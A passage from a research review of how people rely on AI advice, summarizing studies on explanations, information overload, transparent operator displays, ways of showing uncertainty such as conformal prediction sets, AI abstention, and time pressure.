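The cost-benefit and verifiability accounts make different predictions about easy decisions. If explanations help by saving effort, they should add little when people could quickly do the task themselves. If they help by letting people recognize a wrong answer, they should work best on easy decisions. The results for easy mazes fit the cost-benefit account, while those for easy biographies fit the verifiability account.

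The biographies test this point better than the mazes do. Vasconcelos and colleagues used an easy maze only if everyone in a pilot had solved it alone, so there may have been few errors for a path to prevent. People did accept wrong predictions about easy biographies, so there were errors for the highlights to prevent.

Written directions through a maze are a better test of the shortcut account. People followed about as many wrong suggestions with the directions as with no explanation. The shortcut account predicts that they would follow more, because the directions look like an explanation, while a strict reading of the verifiability account predicts fewer, because the directions contain everything needed to find the error. The result fits the cost-benefit account, which predicts no difference when an explanation is tedious to check. However, Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter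 of degree, so they would also consider an explanation poor if it were very slow to check.

This is only weak evidence against the shortcut account, because a list of turns doesn't sound expert the way a well-written argument might. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with an AI's help. Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlights in the text had no notable effect.

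Pure habit doesn't easily explain the bonus experiment, because people became more careful when they had 50 cents to lose. Similarly, in the photocopier study, the empty reason stopped working once the favour was large. Both results suggest that people take shortcuts mainly when little seems to be at stake. That would make the shortcut more a part of the cost-benefit account than a rival to it, since it is one way an explanation can make the AI seem more accurate. The two accounts still differ on whether people would change their minds if they noticed that an explanation was empty. The random highlights suggest that many people don't notice, though some seem to have noticed with the bogus Eurovision explanations.

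## How much time and effort does extra information cost?

An explanation can add from a few seconds to most of a minute to a decision, depending on its format and how much of it people read. The effort is harder to measure. Operators of drones and control rooms often report no extra workload when their displays show more information, and some report a lower workload. Yet in a series of experiments, people who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

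### The inverted U

Researchers studied information overload in managers, accountants and shoppers long before AI advice. *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) reviews 97 articles from this research and traces the central idea to Schroder, Driver and Streufert (1967). As people get more information, their decisions improve up to a point and then quickly get worse, so a graph of decision quality against the amount of information looks like an upside-down U.

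The usual explanation assumes that people process information one piece at a time and hold only a little of it in short-term memory (*The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload*). In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit of short-term memory at about seven items. Cau and Spano's loan-approval screen shows eleven facts, and sometimes eleven bars as well. Users don't have to memorize these because they stay in view, but they do have to keep several facts in mind to weigh them against one another.

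Eppler and Mengis give a classic definition, by which overload occurs when

information-processing requirements > information-processing capacity

The work required and the capacity to do it can both be measured in time. Suppose the emergency doctor has 120 seconds and needs 60 for the X-ray, 45 for the patient and 40 for the AI's paragraph. That adds up to 145 seconds, so the doctor has to skip or rush something, possibly the X-ray or the patient.

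Overload is more likely when information is new, ambiguous or complex, as well as when there is a lot of it, though experienced people can handle more. Overloaded people ignore much of what they receive, struggle to pick out what is relevant and take longer to decide. Eppler and Mengis also list two symptoms that matter for AI advice, a lack of critical evaluation and a false sense of security. If a crowded screen has those effects on a doctor, it could lead the doctor to rely too much on the AI's advice as well as slow the decision.

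### Does the curve hold?

Eppler and Mengis describe the curve as controversial but "finally confirmed". They note that early results, especially in marketing, often contradicted one another, partly because of flawed methods. Russo, Malhotra and others objected to Jacoby and colleagues' studies of shoppers in the 1970s.

Such studies are hard to interpret partly because more information often means more options. A shopper who picks at random finds the best of four brands 25 percent of the time and the best of sixteen about 6 percent. Accuracy would therefore fall as brands were added even if nobody felt overloaded.

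Later work suggests that the curve depends on circumstances. Hahn and colleagues found it only when people were short of time. Otherwise, decisions kept improving as information increased. Results on how overloaded people feel are also mixed. According to the review *Dealing with information overload*, people with more information felt more overloaded in some studies and less in others.

The theory also fits almost any result unless someone specifies in advance where the peak lies, because an improvement can count as the left side of the U and a decline as the right. The more modest claim that a heavy load can make decisions slower or worse is well supported, but designers can't use it to decide whether a heat map or a 150-word rationale is too much. They need measurements of particular displays for that.

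### Seconds per case

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) timed 283 people recruited online as they considered an AI's advice on whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and answered again. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw how much each fact about the student had influenced the prediction, shown as coloured highlights in the table of facts, as a bar chart or as text.

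People took 1.9 times as long to give their final answer with highlights as with the prediction alone, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. These are rough estimates, and the figure for text could be anywhere from 2.7 to 5.9. The researchers added the chart and the text in a second round with a different model, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The table applies these multiples to a hypothetical worker who handles 200 cases a day. It uses the baseline from the researchers' statistical model, about 4 seconds per case without an explanation.

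| Display | Seconds per case | Minutes per day | Extra minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 4.0 | 13 | – |
| With highlights | 7.6 | 25 | 12 |
| With bar chart | 12.8 | 43 | 29 |
| With text | 16.0 | 53 | 40 |

At 40 minutes a day, text would add more than three hours to a five-day week. The true figure would probably be lower, because the baseline is for cases in which the AI disagrees with the user. When the AI agreed with participants' first answer, they spent only 54 percent as long on their final answer. If the AI agreed with the worker on 70 percent of cases, text would add about 27 minutes a day.

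For slower work, the length of the explanation is a better guide to the added time than the same multiples, because a short text doesn't take longer to read when the decision is harder. If each of 200 daily cases normally takes 30 seconds, multiplying that time by four would add five hours a day. A worker who read a 40-second paragraph like the emergency doctor's for each case would spend over two hours a day reading.

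Few people seem to read the explanations carefully. In the second round of Spillner and colleagues' study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of participants missed it. The instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. The multiples therefore measure how long people chose to spend, which is less than a full reading would take.

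The extra seconds did not clearly improve decisions. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent of those that took more than 20. People may have spent longer on harder cases, so this doesn't mean that answering faster improves accuracy.

The slowest displays were also the most persuasive. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, text multiplied the odds that they would switch to the AI's answer by 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9, though both estimates are very imprecise. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched in 77 percent of cases when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong, so even after taking the time to look at an explanation, they could hardly tell good advice from bad. Participants with AI experience were better at telling the two apart, switching in 51 percent of cases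 when the AI was right and 37 percent when it was wrong.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

A display can also use up attention that people need for the case itself. The best-known evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version published in 2021). In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

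Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway. Everyone also saw the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied, in two ways:

- The model was either clear or opaque. A clear model showed its formula, which added, for example, 350,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 dollars per square foot. An opaque model showed only its prediction.
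- The model used either two of the eight facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would follow the formula when it was wrong. One had a single bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had a single bedroom and three. The formula ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced both far too high. A careful person could notice the odd layout and estimate a lower price.

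For ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. They didn't follow those predictions more closely than people with the opaque eight-fact model did, although following the model would have made them more accurate. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price than people who saw an opaque one. The opaque model serves here as the answer without an explanation, so the extra error is a persuasion cost, whatever caused it.

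The later experiments tested possible reasons for the result.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the formula on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Estimates closer to the model's mistake |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical American levels | Estimates closer to the model's mistake |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they saw the model | No detectable effect |
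| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction, and half saw a warning about the odd layout | Estimates closer to the mistake without the warning, no detectable effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for the first three results. The first was information overload, in which the numbers in the formula kept people from noticing the odd layout. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the formula were better at guessing the model's inflated price, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. In the third experiment, the screen showed their own earlier estimate instead.

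The fourth experiment removed the guess, and people who saw the formula still did worse, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation. Some people saw a warning in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. The warning improved estimates on average. Among those who saw it, results for the three-bathroom apartment were almost identical with the clear and opaque models. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, any remaining gap was too small to be statistically significant.

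The researchers read this as support for overload. It is good evidence that people who saw the formula missed the layout or gave it too little weight, but weaker evidence that they had too much to process. The fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, whose formula is short, and nobody measured workload. If the amount of information were the problem, people who saw all eight terms should have been clearly worse at catching mistakes than people who saw two. The researchers found no strong effect like that, although the clear eight-fact model did produce the worst estimates for ordinary apartments.

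Alternatively, the formula may have convinced people that the high price was justified. It adds 350,000 dollars for each extra bathroom, so someone who has just read it may think a small apartment with three bathrooms is worth the money. The red warning would counter this belief as well as distraction. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could record where people look, or show them an equally long formula that gives no reason for the price.

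### Operators who see more and report no extra workload

In 2014, Chen and colleagues expected operators' workload to rise with the level of transparency, but most experiments since then have not found this. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. Workload rose with transparency in only two. It stayed the same or fell in the others that reported it.

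In one of the best-known experiments on Chen and colleagues' three levels of transparency, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants defend a base with unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, choosing between plans that a software agent proposed. The three displays followed the levels, from the basic plan alone to one with reasons and predictions. With more transparency, people accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, and neither the NASA-TLX questionnaire nor eye tracking showed a rise in workload. Most of the experiments on AI explanations failed to find this better discrimination between right and wrong advice.

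In one of the review's two exceptions, people looked at the display for longer at a time when it held more symbols, which suggests they had more to process. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose mainly on the physical demand item, and the researchers suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

Newer experiments mostly agree on workload. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles, with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. With high transparency, they followed more of the right advice, reached correct decisions faster and rated their workload slightly lower. Their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell right advice from wrong, improved, but they also became more inclined to agree with the advice, and they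 rejected no more of the wrong advice than they did with less transparency.

Results were similar with professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions on its own. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected how well the navigators understood the situation and how well they performed, but not their workload.

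The evidence for better performance is less consistent. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that a more transparent display made people faster but no more accurate at choosing unmanned vehicles. When they pooled this result with their group's earlier experiments on the same task, higher transparency improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload. Participants who could choose their own level asked for the fuller display on only 41 percent of missions, and did so more often when a mission seemed difficult.

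### Why these results differ from those for AI advice

The biggest difference is probably that the extra information in these experiments often did part of the operator's job. In the 2024 experiment with students, the better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. Rain and other conditions changed these figures, and the weight given to each figure varied by mission. With the sparse display, students had to work out for themselves how the conditions changed the figures. The fuller display showed the adjusted figures as pairs of bars and marked the better vehicle in green. With an explanation of a film review or a chest X-ray, people usually still have to do the original work and must read the explanation as well.

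*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, also found faster decisions and lower workload with high transparency. Its authors credit their icons and charts, and suggest that previous studies found no such benefits because they had mostly used text.

But text can also reduce effort if it means people don't have to search for the information themselves. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard of charts or a chatbot that answered questions about the same kind of factory data. The chatbot lowered workload overall and saved time on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got more complex. Neither tool made people consistently more accurate.

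The tasks also had definite answers that people could check. When the software in the vehicle experiment failed to account for rain, no rain symbol appeared above the bar, and a student could check the bar against the map. Fok and Weld would say this explanation lets people verify the answer, which a heat map on a lung image rarely does.

Training may matter as well. The students watched a 20-minute presentation, practised on 20 missions without advice, then watched another presentation about the display they would use. After every mission, they learned whether they and the software had been right. Spillner and colleagues' participants got a general introduction and no feedback. But feedback alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Bansal and colleagues' participants got it too.

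Van de Merwe and colleagues also found that 12 of their 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, often students. A display that does some arithmetic for a novice may help an expert less, if the expert no longer needs to do that arithmetic. Real operators also have other jobs to do at the same time. Even in the laboratory, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* found that high transparency did not offset the harm of a shorter time limit.

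People can save effort by checking less, so low workload is not always a good sign. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), more transparency left accuracy and workload unchanged, but people verified the automation less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. The researchers count this as a benefit, and it may be one when the software is reliable, but if the software fails on an important case, an operator who checks less has less chance of catching the error. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found this kind of harm in another vehicle task, where people with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

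Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators, reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, show that workload ratings can stay the same while performance gets worse. When the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, operators reported lower workload and responded faster to faults. In a later experiment, software ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens showed its past and current actions. Operators rated their workload the same with these screens as without them, but they checked the plant's information less and detected fewer deviations from normal operation.

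## Does showing uncertainty help users or burden them?

Showing uncertainty usually takes users little extra time. It can help them judge when to follow an AI, but it improves their decisions less consistently. The clearest burdens come from long lists of possible answers and from gauges that people have to watch while they do something else.

### Five ways to show doubt

Software that suspects pneumonia can show the emergency doctor its uncertainty in five ways:

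- A percentage: "pneumonia, 87 percent".
- A range: "between 78 and 93 percent".
- A verbal hedge: "I'm not certain, but this looks like pneumonia".
- A prediction set, which lists every diagnosis that remains plausible: "pneumonia or heart failure".
- Abstention: the software gives no diagnosis for this X-ray.

A percentage is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. About 80 percent of diagnoses marked "80 percent" should be correct. But calibration alone doesn't make the figure useful. Software that is right on 83 percent of X-rays and shows "83 percent" on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't use the figure to tell which diagnoses are more likely to be wrong.

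Ranges also need to be calibrated. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses responded negatively to graphs with simple ranges but rated graphs with calibrated ranges as clear, trustworthy and useful. These ratings don't show that the nurses would have made better decisions with calibrated ranges.

Prediction sets often come from a method called conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 90 percent of the time. It takes 99 past X-rays with known diagnoses and notes how much probability the software gave to the right diagnosis in each. It sorts these figures from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as a cut-off, say 15 percent. For each new patient, the set then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15 percent. If pneumonia gets 87 percent, the set has one member.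 If pneumonia gets 50 percent, heart failure 40 and chronic lung disease 10, it has two, and the longer set signals more doubt. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the hospital accepts, here 10 percent.

This guarantee holds for any model, but only on average and only if the new patients resemble the past ones. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that it may fail for some kinds of cases, such as those with long sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that the guarantee may lead inexperienced clinicians to calibrate on too few cases. If the hospital calibrated on nine past X-rays, it would have about a 13 percent chance of getting sets that contain the right diagnosis less than 80 percent of the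 time. With 99, the chance would be below 1 percent.

A set can also meet the guarantee and still be useless. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) points out that when there are three possible diagnoses, a list of all three always includes the right one but narrows nothing down. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), a set also doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so it is less clear how a rational person should use a set than how they should use a probability.

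### Percentages

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether each of 40 individuals earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. On their own they were right 65 percent of the time, and the AI was right 75 percent. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

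When the AI's confidence was above 80 percent, people who were shown the confidence figure switched to the AI's prediction more often than people who weren't. Without the figure, people switched at about the same rate whether the AI was confident or not. Showing the figure improved trust calibration, but it didn't make people more accurate. They already agreed with most of the AI's confident predictions, so they had little to gain from trusting those more, and when the AI was unsure, their own predictions were no better than the AI's. The results are grouped by the AI's confidence, not by whether it was right, so they don't show directly how many of its errors people caught.

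The study is also known for finding that explanations did not improve trust calibration. Showing feature weights made no visible difference to when people switched to the AI's prediction. But Zhang and colleagues compared only three groups of nine people, one of which saw the weights, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

A larger experiment did find that showing uncertainty improved decisions. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people each judged 40 cases about income, credit risk or whether a student would pass. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those who saw only its prediction (p = .049), and took no longer. Their confidence in their own decisions also predicted more accurately whether they were right.

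In a second experiment with 600 people, the researchers showed a single probability or a spread of probabilities, each drawn as either a needle on a scale or dots. People did about equally well and equally fast with all four designs, so the extra detail neither helped nor burdened them.

The gain in accuracy may not carry over to real use, because Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to calibrate what people saw, which no system in real use could do. They also don't separate results for right and wrong advice, so people may have followed more right advice, caught more errors, or both. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students corrected more wrong answers with probabilities than with rationales, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

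### Hedges, and scores inside the answer

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when a language model expresses uncertainty in words. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which were right on half of the questions. For one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and for another, with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but". The table gives percentages within each group.

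| Group and answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1 | 48.0 |

Both first-person and impersonal hedges led people to override more of the AI's wrong advice, but also some of its right advice. Overall accuracy rose from 63.9 percent without hedges to 72.8 percent with first-person ones. The rise to 67.9 percent with impersonal hedges was not significant. Neither kind measurably changed how long people took overall, although people in the impersonal group spent longer on questions with a hedged answer (2.23 minutes) than on those without (1.84). People who searched the web without AI scored 74.2 percent, so the hedges mostly restored accuracy that had been lost because of the AI's answers.

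The AI was often wrong, which also favoured hedging. Based on the figures in the table, a first-person hedge improves accuracy only if fewer than about 74 percent of the hedged answers are right (8.4 / 11.4), and an impersonal hedge only if fewer than about 57 percent are. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why hedging every answer could do harm.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted this experiment to numerical scores. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on each uncertain word.

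| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7 | 51.7 | 65.7 |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 |
| Score for each step | 82.0 | 51.9 | 64.6 |
| Shaded words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or time. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more, by about the same amount whether its answers were right or wrong. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose only from about 0.90 to 1.02, while bias (c) moved from about −0.49 to −0.70, which indicates a stronger tendency to agree. Showing the AI's uncertainty in finer detail thus had much the same effect as a persuasive explanation.

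People consulted other sources less often when each step had a score. They clicked on a link in 32 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent without scores, and searched the web in 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people judged the answer's reliability from the scores and felt less need to look elsewhere. Relying on the scores saves effort, but it is a poor substitute for checking when the scores are unreliable. The researchers deliberately did not select for answers with reliable scores, because language models often remain overconfident when they are wrong.

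Highlighting doubtful text can also lower users' ratings of a model, as it did in every category in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). The researchers suspect that their version made people too uncertain. The two studies used different tasks and designs, so a designer can't assume that highlighting will make users more trusting or more wary.

Words also mean different things to different readers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80 percent with "I'm pretty certain it's". The gap between the last two is surprisingly large for near-synonyms, though each phrase had only about 25 readers. In the 2024 preprint of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people agreed only moderately on how much confidence different answers conveyed.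 The average correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.55 in two experiments and 0.34 in a third.

### Short and long prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on 450 people, who identified objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

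People were most accurate with the conformal sets in all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1 percent with these sets and 55.4 percent with the fixed lists. In a follow-up with slightly longer sets, the score fell to 56.9 percent. Sets made people faster at the task with names but had no consistent effect on speed across tasks.

The advantage was largest when the set contained a single answer. No group saw only the AI's best answer every time, so the experiment can't show that sets are better than an ordinary prediction. In two of the tasks, people shown sets were less accurate than the AI alone. For objects that the AI recognized poorly, such as bandages and batteries, they tended to do worse than people who had no help.

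*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) includes the missing comparison, a single prediction. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They worked without AI, or saw one prediction with its probability, ten predictions with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities. Some images were blurred or covered in artificial snow or frost, unlike those the AI had learned from. For these altered images, the table gives the percentage of correct labels, split by whether the AI's top prediction was right.

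| Altered images | No AI | One prediction | Ten predictions | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, top prediction always right | – | 89.6 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Hard, shorter sets, top prediction always wrong | 23.6 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 45.1 |
| Hard, longer sets, top prediction right for one image in ten | 52.2 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 51.1 |

When the top prediction was right, people were about 10 points less accurate with a set of labels than with that prediction alone. They were 28 points more accurate with the set when the top prediction was wrong, because the right label was usually in it. This is unusually direct evidence of a trade-off between right and wrong advice, though each of the hard rows is based on only ten images.

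The sets could be very long. On hard images of the familiar kind, people got 74 percent right when the set averaged 8 labels and 53 percent when it averaged about 51. The images themselves may explain some of that drop. But when people with sets mislabelled a familiar image, the set contained the right label 60 percent of the time. The researchers blame the effort of going through so many options, although they did not measure workload. People with sets or ten predictions also took slightly longer over the whole task.

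### Watching a gauge while driving

A driver in an automated car has to track uncertainty as it changes, which is harder than reading one number. In a 2013 simulator study by Helldin and colleagues, 59 drivers used an automated car in snow, and some of them saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. Those drivers took control faster than the others when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road, and they trusted the car less.

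In a 2019 simulator study, Kunze and colleagues showed drivers the car's uncertainty as a stylized heartbeat with a number while they worked on a visual search task. The display helped drivers calibrate their trust and take over more safely, but it also raised their workload and made them worse at the search task.

The design of the display may explain much of the added workload. Drivers had to look at both the heartbeat and the search task, so according to Wickens's theory, a sound or a vibration would have interfered less. Some of the added workload was also intended, because the display was meant to make drivers look up when the car was struggling, which left them less attention for anything else.

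### When the AI gives no advice

For the images in the last row of the image-labelling table, people were right 52 percent of the time without AI and 41 percent of the time with its single prediction. They would have done better on these images if the AI had abstained from predicting.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. In the study, 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" for two of the decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on those. Participants then rated the mental burden on a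 five-point scale.

| Self-rated financial expertise | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes silent | Burden, AI always advised | Burden, AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent | 38.2% | 53.3% | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Among the 115 self-rated experts, the AI's silence was associated with a lower burden and greater acceptance of its advice. The silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance, since experts who got constant advice became less willing to take it as the task went on. Everyone else felt no less burdened, and their acceptance fell, though that could be due to chance. People's belief in their own expertise predicted how they responded to the silence, but their actual accuracy did not.

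Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' greater acceptance to the lower burden, but they estimate that it explains only 2.3 percentage points of a 15-point difference. The comparison also somewhat favors abstention. When one group got no recommendation, the other was told to choose a particular good option, even if the participant had already picked an equally good one. Such advice would irritate an expert, but the researchers found no sign that these disagreements caused the decline.

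More importantly, the AI's advice was always sound, and the AI withheld it at random. The experiment therefore measures how people feel about selective advice, but it can't show whether withholding advice protects them from errors. A real system would usually withhold advice on difficult cases, and less confident users would have to handle those cases alone.

### Why a confidence figure can be cheap and still fail

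A confidence score takes a second or two to read, but its value depends on the model and the user. Suppose the emergency doctor's software reads 100 X-rays and assigns 95 percent confidence to 60 of its diagnoses and 60 percent confidence to the other 40. If both figures are perfectly calibrated, it will get 3 of the first group wrong and 16 of the second. A sensible doctor accepts the 60 high-confidence diagnoses and works out the other 40 alone.

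The 3 confident errors go unnoticed because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the 57 correct diagnoses. If the software is overconfident and gets only 80 percent of the first group right, 12 errors go unnoticed. Such overconfidence is common. Cresswell and colleagues note that modern neural networks don't produce calibrated probabilities by default, so developers have to check and correct them.

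Whether the warning helps depends on what the doctor knows about the 40 doubtful X-rays. With perfect calibration, accepting all of the software's diagnoses would give 81 right answers. A doctor who acts on the warning and gets 55 percent of the doubtful cases right ends up with 79, which is slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues' participants had a similar result, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. A doctor who has examined the patients and gets 75 percent of the doubtful cases right ends up with 87.

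## Are explanations useful when time is short?

Explanations can be useful when time is short, mainly if the user can check them at a glance. In the one experiment that tested written rationales under a time limit, most of their benefit disappeared. The evidence is limited because many experiments on time pressure don't compare explained with unexplained AI advice.

### Three kinds of pressure

People can be short of time in different ways. An emergency doctor may have a deadline for each case, such as two minutes for an X-ray. A radiologist may have no limit per scan but 80 to read before the shift ends. An insurance clerk may earn a bonus for speed or lose pay for mistakes.

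These pressures affect the tradeoffs of checking an AI's advice in different ways. Under a deadline, time the doctor spends on an explanation leaves less time for the same patient. With a queue, it leaves less time for other patients, so a quick decision on an easy scan can free up time for a careful one on a hard scan. A bonus for speed gives the doctor a reason to check less, while a penalty for mistakes gives a reason to check more. Experiments often combine several of these pressures, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a result.

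### Medicines for aliens

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments. People recruited online played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, sometimes through an intermediate symptom. The best medicine treated the most symptoms and scored 1 point, a correct but second-best one scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, so alone it would have scored 70 percent of the possible points. Its explanation was the intermediate symptom that led to its choice.

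One group of participants got no AI help. A second group saw the AI's recommendation and explanation along with the alien. A third saw them only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth got a random mix of all three conditions.

In the main experiment, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw two timers, one for the whole shift and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned red at zero, but people could continue. People without timers had the same 20-minute shift and a chance at the same bonus for the best performer, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing the timers. The table gives accuracy and overreliance in percent, with overreliance including cases where people followed second-best advice.

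| Help | Accuracy, no timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 86 | – | 51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77 | 76 | 41 | 74 | 41 | 59 |
| Own answer first | 79 | 79 | 36 | 76 | 55 | 44 |
| Random mix | 73 | 76 | 50 | 73 | 54 | 44 |

Without timers, the three kinds of AI help did about equally well on every measure. With timers, people who saw the advice first became much faster than the other groups with AI help, and followed 59 percent of the bad advice instead of 41 percent. Their accuracy barely fell. People without AI help lost 15 points of accuracy, so the help raised accuracy more with timers (23 points) than without them (11 points), even though people used it less critically.

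Whether advice should come first then depends on the kind of pressure. At these average speeds, a user could treat about 29 aliens in a 20-minute shift with advice first, and about 22 when answering first themselves. Advice first would earn about 22 points and lose about 8 to wrong or second-best prescriptions, while answering first would earn about 17 and lose about 5. Someone with a full waiting room might prefer advice first, but being able to treat seven more patients doesn't help a doctor who has only one, or anyone for whom a wrong prescription is much worse than a delay.

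An earlier experiment with 159 people had a weaker result. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When the advice was shown first, overreliance rose only from 51 percent without the timer to 56 percent with it, which could be chance. People who had worked with the timer kept up their pace after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If this also happens at work, being rushed could affect how a doctor uses the software later, when there is more time.

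Neither experiment had a group that saw the recommendation without the explanation, so the experiments can't show whether the explanation contributed to the overreliance. Swaroop and colleagues list this comparison as a question for later work and note that their explanation was easy to verify.

### Help that depends on the user

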